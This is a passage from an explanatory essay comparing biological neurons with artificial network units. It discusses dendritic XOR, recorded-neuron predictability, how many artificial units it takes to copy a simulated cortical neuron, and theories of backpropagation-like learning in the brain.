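Minsky and Papert showed that a single threshold unit can't perform this operation. To turn on for either input alone, the unit would need each weight to exceed its threshold. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. The sum of the two weights therefore exceeds the threshold too, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are on. But three threshold units are enough. One turns on if the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, another turns on if the sum exceeds 1.5, and an output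 unit subtracts the second from the first.

The branch may still compute a weighted sum. It responds to its total excitation, which can be a sum of inputs, but the fixed function applied to that total rises and then falls instead of rising and staying up. A single artificial unit with a function of that shape can also compute XOR. Gidon's result therefore refutes the claim that a human neuron can do no more than a threshold unit, but copying the operation takes only a few extra artificial units. The result also shows only that a dendrite can do this, not how often it does so in a living brain.

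### Signals outside the chemical synapse

Some signals reach a neuron by other routes. They change the formula in different ways:

- **Neuromodulators**, such as dopamine and serotonin, can make a neuron respond more or less strongly to all its inputs. In the integrate-and-fire example, a chemical that doubled the effect of every input would turn a drive of 20 millivolts into 40 and raise the rate from 34 to about 88 spikes per second.
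- **Neuropeptides** are small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells with which the sender has no synapse, and their effects can last for minutes. They add connections that are missing from a wiring diagram.
- **Electrical junctions** pass current in proportion to the voltage difference between two cells. This contributes an ordinary weighted term, but the input is the neighbour's voltage, even when the neighbour isn't spiking, and each cell acts on the other.
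- **Glia**, the brain's other main class of cells, clear transmitter away from synapses and regulate the fluid around neurons. By doing so, they can make the weights drift with recent activity. Researchers disagree about how much glia contribute to computation beyond this.

Mac Shine's remark to Quanta Magazine that a neural network has no obvious place for neuromodulators is fair to a plain artificial unit, which only adds its inputs. A neuromodulator multiplies them. Transformers already multiply activations by one another, and networks of plain units can approximate multiplication, since

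x × y = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

Each square is a function of a weighted sum, so the staircase described earlier can approximate it. For x and y between 0 and 1, 49 hidden units for the left square and 24 for the right are enough to keep the total error to at most 0.02. Slow chemical effects also need memory, which loops can supply as they do for the voltage.

The evidence from dendrites and chemistry therefore shows that one plain artificial unit can't replace one neuron in general, but it leaves open whether a network of units can. The size of the network needed depends on how well its structure suits the task, as Dehghani found in a simulation. The target was a function of six inputs that depended mainly on the products of three pairs. A weighted sum of the raw inputs left a mean squared error of 0.0437. Adding three small non-linear elements, each fed by one of the pairs, reduced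 the error to 0.0309, but only to 0.0393 when Dehghani shuffled which inputs went to which element. A network with random, untrained hidden units needed about 40 of them to match the three correctly paired elements. A trained network might have needed fewer, so the comparison doesn't establish a minimum. Researchers have measured the network size needed more directly by fitting deep networks to detailed models of single neurons.

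### Predicting recorded neurons

All these mechanisms exist, but they may matter little in a brain's ordinary activity. Christopher Lynn, a physicist at Yale, tested this using recordings of neural activity in a study published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Physics* in May 2026.

Lynn divided the recordings into short time windows and marked each neuron as active or silent in each window. For one output neuron with n inputs, a complete description would give the probability of activity for each of the 2^n input patterns. Lynn used far less: how often the output neuron is active, and how often it is active together with each input separately. Many models agree with those figures. The one that assumes nothing further, called the maximum entropy model, turns out to be

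P(active) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n)

where each x is 1 for an active input and 0 for a silent one, and σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is an artificial unit. Lynn did not assume that neurons work like one. The formula follows from using only the separate relation between the output and each input.

Lynn measured entropy, the uncertainty about whether a neuron will be active, rather than counting correct guesses, which would be a poor way to score this model. The hippocampus recording covers 1,485 mouse neurons over 70,338 windows, and the neurons are active in only 1.85 per cent of windows on average, so a model that always predicts silence is right about 98 per cent of the time. For a neuron active in 1.85 per cent of windows, the entropy is about 0.13 bits per window. A model that explains 90 per cent of it leaves about 0.013 bits.

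The weighted sum explained more than 90 per cent of the entropy in recordings from the hippocampus and visual cortex of mice, and 62 per cent in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The worm's figure may be lower because many of its neurons signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, so marking them as active or silent discards more information. The unexplained entropy could come from interactions among inputs, unrecorded inputs, delayed effects or noise. Lynn had expected simple dependencies, interactions and noise to contribute about equally. "I was so surprised," he said, according to Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026).

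In Lynn's model, many inputs can act at once, as long as their effects add together, so Scientific Frontline overstates the result when it describes the neurons as "tiny on-off switches" driven by one input at a time. The inputs are other recorded neurons, which need not have synapses onto the output neuron. Two cells that respond to the same location in a maze will tend to be active in the same time windows even if neither influences the other, so a good prediction of one from the other reveals little about how either cell combines the signals it receives.

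### Rare combinations of inputs

In *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (June 2026), the Harvard neuroscientists Safaai and Sabatini challenged the idea that predicting a neuron's activity reveals its mechanism. They showed that a neuron whose inputs interact strongly can look additive if the combinations of inputs that would reveal those interactions rarely occur.

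A neuron that computes XOR behaves differently from one that computes OR only when both inputs are active. If that almost never happens, the two neurons behave alike, and a weighted sum describes them both. Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron with four pairs of inputs, each of which raised the chance of firing only when exactly one member of the pair was active. When both members of a pair were active just 0.5 per cent of the time, an additive model captured 91 per cent of the information that the inputs carried about the output. When all four states of each pair were equally common, it captured almost none, even though the neuron followed the same rule.

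Lynn also checked how often the output neuron was active together with two or three inputs. In the hippocampus, the model's predictions agreed with the data within experimental error for more than 99.8 per cent of such combinations. The simulated XOR neuron passes a similar test almost as well, because these figures are averages in which rare combinations have very little effect.

Safaai and Sabatini then applied the idea to the hippocampus recording that Lynn had used. They took groups of three inputs, which have eight possible patterns, and estimated the output neuron's response to each pattern. They kept these responses fixed and changed only how much each pattern counted. Across 776 groups, an additive model captured a median of 75.4 per cent of the available information when the patterns counted according to their actual frequencies. The median fell to 67.9 per cent when they treated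 the inputs as independent of one another, and to 45.9 per cent when all eight patterns counted equally.

Of the 674 groups in which the additive model had captured at least half of the information at the actual frequencies, 324 dropped below half under equal weighting. None of 13,480 simulated groups with truly additive responses did so, which makes chance an implausible explanation. Safaai and Sabatini also tested directly whether the effect of one input depended on another, using the scale on which Lynn's model adds inputs. It did in 673 of the 674 groups, by more than expected from simulated additive neurons. In the visual cortex, where the data allowed only pairs of inputs to be tested, the additive model's share of the information fell less, from 60.2 to 51.1 per cent while the mice viewed natural images.

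These figures do not estimate how common interactions are, because Safaai and Sabatini chose groups in which the problem was likely to appear. In a further check, they selected inputs without regard to their relation to the output, and 259 of 350 groups dropped below half. This check was also limited to groups that had looked additive at first and had enough data. Each neuron also receives signals from thousands of other cells. If unrecorded signals vary with the recorded ones, a neuron that only adds its inputs can appear to do something more complicated.

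Equal weighting is also artificial. In the hippocampus groups, the rarest pattern typically occurred in about 0.3 per cent of windows, and equal weighting raises this to 12.5 per cent. The actual frequencies are right for predicting what a neuron will do on an ordinary day, but not for copying the rule it follows, because a copy that fails on rare patterns may fail when something unusual happens to the animal.

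### A neuron that looks simpler from further away

Dehghani identified another way for a complicated neuron to look simple. In Dehghani's example, from October 2026, a neuron has two branches with three inputs each. The inputs are independent, and each is on half of the time. The neuron's probability of firing is

P = 0.06 + 0.40 × (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

The neuron fires 6 per cent of the time if neither branch has all three inputs on, 46 per cent if one branch does, and 86 per cent if both do. This rule includes no separate effect for any single input. Still, an additive model captures 55 per cent of the information that the inputs carry about firing, because switching on any one input makes a full set of three more likely, which raises the average probability of firing from 11 to 21 per cent.

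Now suppose an experimenter can measure only how active each branch is, on a scale that saturates at 2. A branch with two inputs on gives the same reading as a branch with all three on, although only the branch with all three on affects firing. All three inputs are on in a quarter of the cases where a branch reads 2, and a full set adds 40 points to the probability of firing, so a reading of 2 adds 10 points on average. The neuron therefore seems to fire 6, 16 or 26 per cent of the time when no branch, one branch or both branches read 2, as if each branch made a separate contribution of 10 points.

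Finally, suppose that the experimenter can measure only the average of the two branches, as a stand-in for the state of the cell body. The probability of firing then rises smoothly with this single number, from 6 to 26 per cent, much as it would in an artificial unit. Dehghani used two models to calculate how additive the neuron appears at each stage. One assumes that each step up the scale changes the weighted sum by the same amount, while the other allows each reading its own effect.

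| What the experimenter measures | Information about firing (bits) | Additive share, equal steps | Additive share, separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 0.157 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Two branches | 0.029 | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Average of the branches | 0.024 | 98.9% | 100% |

The 100 per cent is true by definition, because a single measurement has nothing to interact with. The information column shows that the neuron appears almost perfectly additive only after 85 per cent of the information about its firing has been lost. Coarser measurement does not always make the neuron appear more additive. When Dehghani weighted the branches 0.6 and 0.4 instead of equally, the final figure in the equal-steps column fell from 98.9 to 78.4 per cent.

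Dehghani's example doesn't explain away Lynn's result, and Dehghani doesn't claim that it does. The table gives percentages of the information that survives measurement, whereas Lynn reported a percentage of all the uncertainty about the neuron's activity. By Lynn's measure, the additive model in the example explains 13.6 per cent with all six inputs and 3.7 per cent at the last stage, far below 90. Dehghani also derives a limit that favours Lynn. If recorded neurons already explain more than 90 per cent of the uncertainty, no other variable, including anything on the dendrites, can explain more than a further 10 per cent. For the worm, the corresponding limit is 38 per cent.

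A neuron can score high by Lynn's standard even when its firing depends on an interaction between inputs. Suppose that, 97 per cent of the time, a neuron fires if two inputs are both on or both off and stays silent otherwise. An additive model of the two inputs explains nothing, because neither input alone changes the odds of firing. But if the recording includes another neuron that signals whether the inputs agree, an additive model using that neuron explains 82 per cent of the uncertainty. This figure approaches 100 as the rule becomes more reliable. The activity of every recorded neuron is the output of other cells' computations, so some recorded neurons may already carry the results of interactions that the model leaves out.

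### What further recordings could settle

Lynn's result is encouraging for a builder because a weighted sum of other neurons' recorded activity predicts most of what a mouse neuron does under the conditions of the experiment. This is strong evidence against the view that every neuron's activity is too complicated for simple models to describe. The result does not extend to the timing of spikes within a window, which Lynn's method discards, or to conditions in which rare combinations become common. It also does not show that a network built entirely from weighted-sum units would behave like the original, since each unit's errors would enter the inputs of others.

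The critics have shown that the same data are compatible with neurons that add their synaptic inputs and with neurons that do not, but they have not shown that interactions on the dendrites contribute much to a neuron's computation in a living brain. Safaai and Sabatini point out that settling the question will require recording a neuron together with all of its inputs, on a large scale. Dehghani proposes measuring how much the voltages on a neuron's branches improve predictions of its spikes, then disturbing the neuron, for example by inhibiting a single branch, to see whether a weighted sum still predicts its response.

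## How many artificial units it takes to copy one neuron

Recordings from living brains always miss some of a neuron's inputs, but in a computer simulation the experimenter supplies every input and can read off the exact response. Researchers can then train artificial networks of different sizes to reproduce that response and find how large a network has to be. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) did this for a simulated neuron from a rat's cortex. Its result is the source of the popular claim that one neuron is equivalent to about 1,000 artificial units.

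### The simulated rat cell

The first target was an easy one, a leaky integrate-and-fire model with 100 synapses. The artificial network received the spikes at each synapse over the last 80 milliseconds and had to predict whether the model would fire in the current millisecond. One hidden unit was enough. It had 8,000 weights, one for each synapse in each millisecond. After training, the weights were exponentially smaller for older spikes, as the model's leak requires.

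Beniaguev and colleagues scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond that contains one than in a randomly chosen millisecond that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The single unit scored 0.9971.

The main target was a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the large neurons of the cortex. It had the branching shape of a real rat neuron, twelve kinds of ion channel on its dendrites, and 1,278 synapses that received random spikes. Ordinary layered networks failed to copy it, however wide or deep they were, but a convolutional network succeeded. Each unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every moment to the recent outputs of the layer below. With seven layers of 128 units, the network scored 0.9911 and accounted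 for 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version of the work, gives a range of five to eight layers.

An AUC of 0.9911 means that if a neuron fires once per second, the network will, on average, score about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds higher than the one with the spike. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* describes the result as 99 per cent accuracy, which is misleading because a network that always predicted silence for such a neuron would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

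Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, which make neighbouring inputs interact. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9913. One hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other features of the cell also make it hard to copy. In a separate test on a single branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors, four hidden units were enough. One responded mainly to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, an order that no weighted sum of firing rates could detect.

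### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 units, and Quanta Magazine reported that most of the successful networks had about 1,000. A few days later, St Jules (2021) inferred in a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, that people who ignored this figure would probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. At 1,000 units per neuron, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would correspond to 86 trillion artificial units, which would make human-level AI look more distant to anyone who forecasts it by counting units.

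That multiplication is unreliable because the pyramidal cell is not a typical neuron. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few inputs each. They should take far fewer units to copy.

The number of layers is less of an obstacle than the number of units. Sutskever's ten-layer network would need 50 to 80 layers. According to Quanta Magazine, networks that classify images often have more than 50 layers.

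London warned the magazine against concluding that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial unit. A network with far more units per layer might need only one layer, so neither the number of layers nor the number of units directly measures complexity.

The number of units also leaves out the weights. The seven-layer network has about 10 million, or more than 11,000 per unit. A copy of a whole brain might not have to store all of them separately for every neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that, in their picture, learning at the synapses changes only the weights on the network's inputs, while the deeper layers, which describe how this type of cell responds, stay fixed. Similar enough neurons could share those layers, although the computer would still have to run them for each neuron at every moment.

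### A much smaller copy of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound on the size needed, because training can miss a smaller network that would work as well. They released their simulated data so that others could look for one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that copies a neuron and was designed to resemble one. This ELM neuron keeps several memory values that decay as a membrane voltage does, each at its own rate. At every time step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the new inputs with the current memories and computes an update. In a second version, the small network receives only the total of the inputs on each stretch of dendrite.

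All the networks below reached an AUC of at least 0.991 on the same simulated cell. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are weights.

| Copying network | Parameters | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with loops | 266,000 | 208 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 6.3 |
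| Smallest ELM neuron with branches | 5,329 | 4.2 |

The smallest copy has 90 elements instead of 896 units: 45 branch totals, 30 hidden units and 15 memories. A single artificial unit with one weight per synapse would have 1,278 weights, so by this count, copying the simulated neuron takes about four times as many weights as a single unit with the same inputs.

The copy is small because its structure suits the cell. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the fit became much worse, so the branches can't simply be added together. The fit also worsened when they ignored which synapses were neighbours. Dehghani's simulation showed the same dependence on structure.

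Between 2020 and 2023, the number of parameters needed to copy the same simulated neuron fell by a factor of nearly 1,900. Most of the original figure was therefore due to the kind of network used to copy it, and a better design might reduce the number further.

### Whether hard to copy means powerful

Even the smallest possible copy would not show how much useful computation a neuron does. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody had measured how many neurons it takes to copy an artificial unit. Each kind of system can need many of its own parts to imitate one part of the other. Suppose, for example, that neurons signal by the number of spikes they send. A neuron that fires at most 100 times per second can send only one spike in ten milliseconds, so conveying an artificial unit's output in that time, in steps of 1 per cent, would take 100 neurons even without noise.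 Copying one unit would then take 100 neurons, although copying one neuron takes 1,000 units. Irving guessed that a reverse comparison could easily cut the figure of 1,000 by a factor of ten.

Irving's other objection was that the ratio may shrink when a network copies many neurons together. If 100 neurons carry noisy versions of the same quantity, a copy of the group may need to reproduce only that quantity. A network of 896 units would then use about nine units per neuron. The ratio could also grow, because each copied neuron's errors would feed into the others, and each copy might have to be more accurate to compensate. Beniaguev and colleagues copied one cell at a time, so their results don't show whether the ratio would shrink or grow.

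Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that much of a neuron's complexity may serve no useful function. In a digital chip, a transistor only has to be on or off, but even a first approximation of its physical behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters. Byrnes expects that the neurons behind human intelligence also have a useful function much simpler than their full behaviour. He is less confident about microscopic worms, which have so few neurons that they may need to exploit every detail of how each one behaves.

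One weakness of the analogy is that engineers design chips so that the quirks of a transistor don't matter, while brains may not have evolved that way. But a brain has to keep working as its cells die and its temperature changes, so its computations can't depend on every detail of every cell. The AUC can't show which details matter, because it penalises errors in useless details as much as errors in useful ones. A better test is to compare networks of complex and simple neurons on a task.

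Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, trained networks to classify small photographs using either point neurons or neurons with 120 dendritic compartments, and gave both kinds the same number of input connections. With few neurons and few connections, the branched neurons did better. With 64 neurons and 1,200 connections per neuron, they had a small advantage when inhibition subtracted from the signal and no clear advantage when it divided the signal. The model neurons had no spikes and the task did not depend on timing, so the experiment left out some ways dendrites might be useful. But the results support Irving's suspicion that the value of a complex neuron falls as the number of neurons grows.

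The value of complex neurons also depends on how they are wired. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) compared networks for recognising spoken digits in which each ELM neuron received inputs from either neighbouring or random sound frequencies. Neighbouring frequencies worked better, but the difference shrank as the neurons became more complex and disappeared at the highest complexity tested. Complex neurons could make up for poor wiring, which suggests that well-wired networks can manage with simpler neurons.

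All these objections suggest that 1,000 is too high, but the simulation may also be too simple. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the study compares a model with a model, and a real neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out. The simulated neuron also receives random inputs, unlike a neuron in a brain. These inputs may force the network to learn responses that a brain seldom uses, which would fit Lynn's (2025) finding, in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, that simple artificial units describe most recorded neurons. Or they may rarely produce the organised bursts of input that make dendrites respond most strongly.

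### Human neurons

The rat figure might also be too low for people, whose cortical neurons are larger. The dendrites of a neuron in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex have a total length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 millimetres in rodents, according to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared 12 simulated human neurons with 12 simulated rat neurons. A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Instead of looking for the smallest adequate network, they trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to copy each cell. They turned its score into a "functional complexity index":

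FCI = ½ × log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC))

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The copies of human neurons therefore fell about twice as far short of a perfect score. The ranking of the cells stayed much the same when Aizenbud and colleagues changed the number of layers, but the index values depend on the network they chose.

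The difference comes partly from human neurons' larger dendrites and partly from their synapses. Aizenbud and colleagues gave the simulated human cells more NMDA receptors than the rat cells and made those receptors respond more steeply to voltage. When they gave every cell rat synapses, the difference shrank but did not disappear. However, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons generate NMDA spikes less readily than rodent neurons, apparently because human dendrites are wider. If so, the simulations may exaggerate the difference.

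Steigman (2026), announcing the study for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote that the harder a neuron is to imitate, the more computationally powerful it is. Irving's and Byrnes's objections also apply to this inference, because the index measures only how hard a neuron is to copy.

The study also doesn't show that a human neuron needs more than 1,000 units. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the released collection of trained networks, lists an AUC above 0.992 for every human cell, using a network of 384 units. That is higher than the 0.9911 that Beniaguev and colleagues obtained with 896 units. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the dendrites in the study's simulations had no voltage-dependent channels apart from the NMDA receptors, which made the targets easier in one respect.

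### Building networks from complex units

Segev told Quanta Magazine that AI developers should replace each simple unit with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron. Anthony Zador answered that whether this would bring any advantage was an open question. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested the idea by connecting ELM neurons into a network with loops, which let them separately vary the number of neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of its connections.

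The networks were tested on two tasks. In one, the network received two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and had to output their sum. In the other, it received text from Wikipedia and predicted each next character. Performance on both tasks improved with more neurons and with more complex neurons. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the best network had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity. For one parameter total on the text task, the best network tested had 512 neurons with 15 memories each. With four times as many parameters, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memories each.

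Spieler and colleagues explain this by treating each neuron as a noisy channel. The useful information in a layer of N neurons is

I = ½ × [log₂(1 + s/1^β) + log₂(1 + s/2^β) + … + log₂(1 + s/N^β)]

Here s is the ratio of signal to noise in each neuron, which rises with the number of parameters the neuron has. Each extra neuron adds a term to the sum, but the terms get smaller because the neurons increasingly repeat one another. The exponent β sets how quickly this happens. As an illustration, let β be 1, let s equal the number of parameters per neuron, and ignore the cost of connections. A budget of 16 parameters then gives the following results:

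| Neurons | Parameters per neuron | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.04 |

With 64 parameters, the best split is eight neurons with eight parameters each. Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles both the number of neurons and the parameters per neuron, which is close to what happened on the text task. With β and the other constants fitted to the experiments, the formula reproduced the shape of the measured curves.

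The result answers Zador's question for this family of networks, in which complex units bring an advantage up to a point. It also suggests why a brain with limited resources might use complex neurons. The best networks for text had 15 to 25 memories per neuron, close to the 15 to 20 it took to copy the rat cell. This may be a coincidence, since the best number rises with the budget.

The implications for mainstream AI are weaker. Spieler and colleagues' main experiments used only ELM neurons, in networks far smaller than current language models. In preliminary experiments with transformers, they report a similar trade-off between the number and size of attention heads, the modules that pass information between words. An attention head already contains many artificial units, so a transformer is less purely a network of simple units than it seems. The experiments also did not show that ELM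 networks outperform transformers. On the text task, Spieler and colleagues measured their networks' remaining error from a floor set by an earlier transformer's score.

Networks of simple units can also outperform a single, more complex unit without imitating a neuron. In the 2023 work, a single ELM neuron with 150 memories had to judge whether a path connected two dots in an image of about 16,000 pixels, which it received one pixel at a time. It was right 77 per cent of the time, on a task that the original transformer failed to learn. Two networks designed for long sequences, S4 and Mega, reached 88 and 98 per cent by stacking many layers.

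## Whether brains and artificial networks learn alike

An artificial network that copied every neuron in a brain would stop matching the brain once either of them learned something, unless both changed their connections in similar ways. The universality theorems don't provide a way to find the right weights. Artificial networks find them by backpropagation, which most neuroscientists thought for about 30 years that brains could not use.

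### Backpropagation in a small network

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output unit. The input is 1, and its weights to the hidden units are 0.5 and 0.8, so those units have activities of 0.5 and 0.8. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −0.5. The output is therefore (1 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1. If the target is 1, the error is 0.9.

The two output weights change as a single unit's weights do. With a step size of 0.1, they rise by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. The hidden units have no targets, so backpropagation calculates an error for each by multiplying the output error by the weight that links the unit to the output. The first hidden unit gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the second gets 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45. The second error is negative because that unit lowers the output and should have been less active. The weights into the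 hidden units then change by 0.09 and −0.045. After all four changes, the output is 0.29 instead of 0.1.

In a deeper network, each unit multiplies the error of every unit it feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of its own fixed function, which is 1 in this example.

### What a brain would need

A synapse can respond only to what happens nearby, such as arriving spikes, the voltage of the receiving cell and the chemicals around it. Whittington and Bogacz (2019) explain in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* that this is a problem for backpropagation, because the right change to a synapse on a hidden neuron depends on an error that arises further along the network. Most synapses transmit in only one direction, so the error would have to come back by a separate path.

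That return path would need the same connection strengths as the forward one, 1 and −0.5 in the example, and would have to keep matching them as learning changed the forward path. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Pairs of neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always, and the two connections could still differ in strength.

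A neuron would also have to send its activity forwards and its error backwards without mixing them up. A computer does this in separate phases, storing the activities from the forward pass until the errors arrive. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* points out that each neuron would have to wait for errors from the neurons ahead of it before adjusting its own synapses.

A brain could avoid these difficulties by broadcasting a single signal to all its neurons, as it does with dopamine. But if both hidden neurons in the example received an error of 0.9, the second would become more active instead of less. With the output weights held fixed, the output would rise to 0.145, compared with 0.2125 when each neuron gets its own error. Whittington and Bogacz report that learning from a global signal is slow and does not scale with the size of the network.

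The weights don't have to match as closely as researchers once thought. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, sent errors back through random connections and found that networks still learned. In the example, a positive return weight would at first give the second hidden neuron an error with the wrong sign. But positive output errors raise that neuron's forward weight from −0.5 towards zero, which reduces the mismatch. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* reports that the method has trouble in deeper networks and that matching signs are the most important condition for good performance.

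### Errors carried by separate neurons

In predictive coding, a widely studied theory of the cortex, some neurons represent things and others signal the difference between a prediction and what happens. Whittington and Bogacz describe a version that closely approximates backpropagation. Each unit has a partner that holds its error, the unit's activity minus the activity the previous layer predicts. During learning, the output is fixed at the target, and the hidden activities shift until each hidden error equals the error in the next layer times the connecting weight.

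In the example, the hidden activities settle at 0.9 and 0.6. The output error is then 0.4, and the hidden errors are 0.4 and −0.2. Backpropagation gave errors of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.45, which are in the same proportions. Each synapse can now change using only the activity of the two cells it joins.

The match isn't exact, because the hidden activities have changed. Backpropagation changes the second output weight more than the first, whereas this scheme changes the first more. The two methods agree fully only in a limit where the error neurons are almost silent, and *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* acknowledges that spiking neurons may be unable to signal such small errors reliably. The scheme also assumes that neurons are paired one to one, which doesn't fit the diffuse wiring of the cortex.

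*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) removed the pairing. In the simulation, one population of cells in each brain area carries errors and another carries representations, and learning runs continuously, without phases. The model learned about as well as conventional networks across many areas. As evidence for error neurons, Max and colleagues cite cells in humans, monkeys, mice and birds that respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli. These cells could have other functions, however, and the model's success shows only that such a circuit could work.

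### Errors carried by changes over time

O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that the cortex needs no error neurons. On this theory, the same neurons first represent a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. In the example, the output neuron's activity would rise from 0.1 to 1, and two-way connections would pass the change back to the hidden neurons. A synapse would strengthen if activity rose between the prediction and the outcome, and weaken if it fell.

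O'Reilly cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a dish ten times for 200 milliseconds each. The synapse strengthened when both neurons went from 25 to 50 spikes per second halfway through each stimulation, and weakened when they went from 50 to 25. A steady rate of 25 or 50 produced no net change. This counts against the simplest form of Hebb's proposal, in which joint activity strengthens a connection, because the steady 50 condition had the most activity but did not strengthen the synapse.

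The result supports the rule at a single synapse when experimenters impose the activity. It does not show whether a living cortex delivers predictions and outcomes in the right order, and the synapses would need some signal to mark which is which. O'Reilly suggests that regular bursts from the cortex to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, provide the timing. O'Reilly calls the conclusion that no other theory is adequate "deliberately provocative", and Max and colleagues interpret the evidence on error neurons in the opposite way.

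### Errors carried by dendrites

A third proposal is that neurons keep errors apart from ordinary signals by receiving them in different parts of the cell. Feedback from other brain areas tends to reach the far ends of a neuron's dendrites, while sensory signals arrive near the cell body. The best evidence comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in February 2026.

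In most tasks, nobody knows which neurons should become more active. Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the neurons themselves. They trained six mice to rotate a pattern on a screen using two groups of four or five neurons each. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. They then measured whether each neuron's dendrites responded more or less strongly than expected from activity near its cell body.

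In all six mice, dendrites in the first group responded more strongly while the error was shrinking than while it was growing, and dendrites in the second group did the opposite. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. When Francioni and colleagues activated inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned poorly. Mark Harnett, who led the work, called it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching in the cortex, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

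The signals were weak. A decoder using all the recorded dendrites correctly predicted whether a trial would succeed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The signals also tracked how fast the error changed, whereas standard backpropagation sends the error itself. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals originate, or how far they guide changes in synapses rather than contribute to the neurons' ongoing computation. The neurons they studied controlled the screen directly, so the experiment did not test whether errors pass back through several layers. In simulations by Max and colleagues, models that compute errors in dendrites failed beyond two brain areas.

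### Trial and error in songbirds

Other parts of the brain may learn without sending errors backward. In *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a brain region zebra finches use to learn their songs. According to the theory they tested, one input to the region marks the moment in the song and another carries random variations. If a variation improves the song, dopamine strengthens the timing synapses that were active just before it arrived, so the bird is more likely to repeat the variation at that moment.

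The theory predicts that timing inputs end on the receiving cells' spines, small protrusions that keep their chemistry separate, and that variation inputs end on the shaft of the dendrite, where they can affect many spines at once. In electron microscope images from two birds, 79 per cent of the contact area of timing inputs was on spines in the larger sample, compared with 47 per cent for variation inputs. In a simulation, it took at least four variation inputs on spines to match the effect of one on the shaft.

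This kind of learning estimates how a small change affects the error, which backpropagation calculates. It is less efficient because when many neurons vary at once, each one's contribution is hard to detect among the others. Wiring diagrams from two adult birds can't confirm that the synapses change as the theory requires, but they make it plausible that brains use more than one learning method.

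### Why forecasters care about the learning rule

Some forecasters think the timeline for human-level AI depends decisively on whether brains and artificial networks learn alike. If the brain uses something like backpropagation, evolution and engineers have found the same solution, and scaling up current systems may be enough for human-level AI. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but produced something better instead, current methods may lack an important ingredient that nobody has identified.

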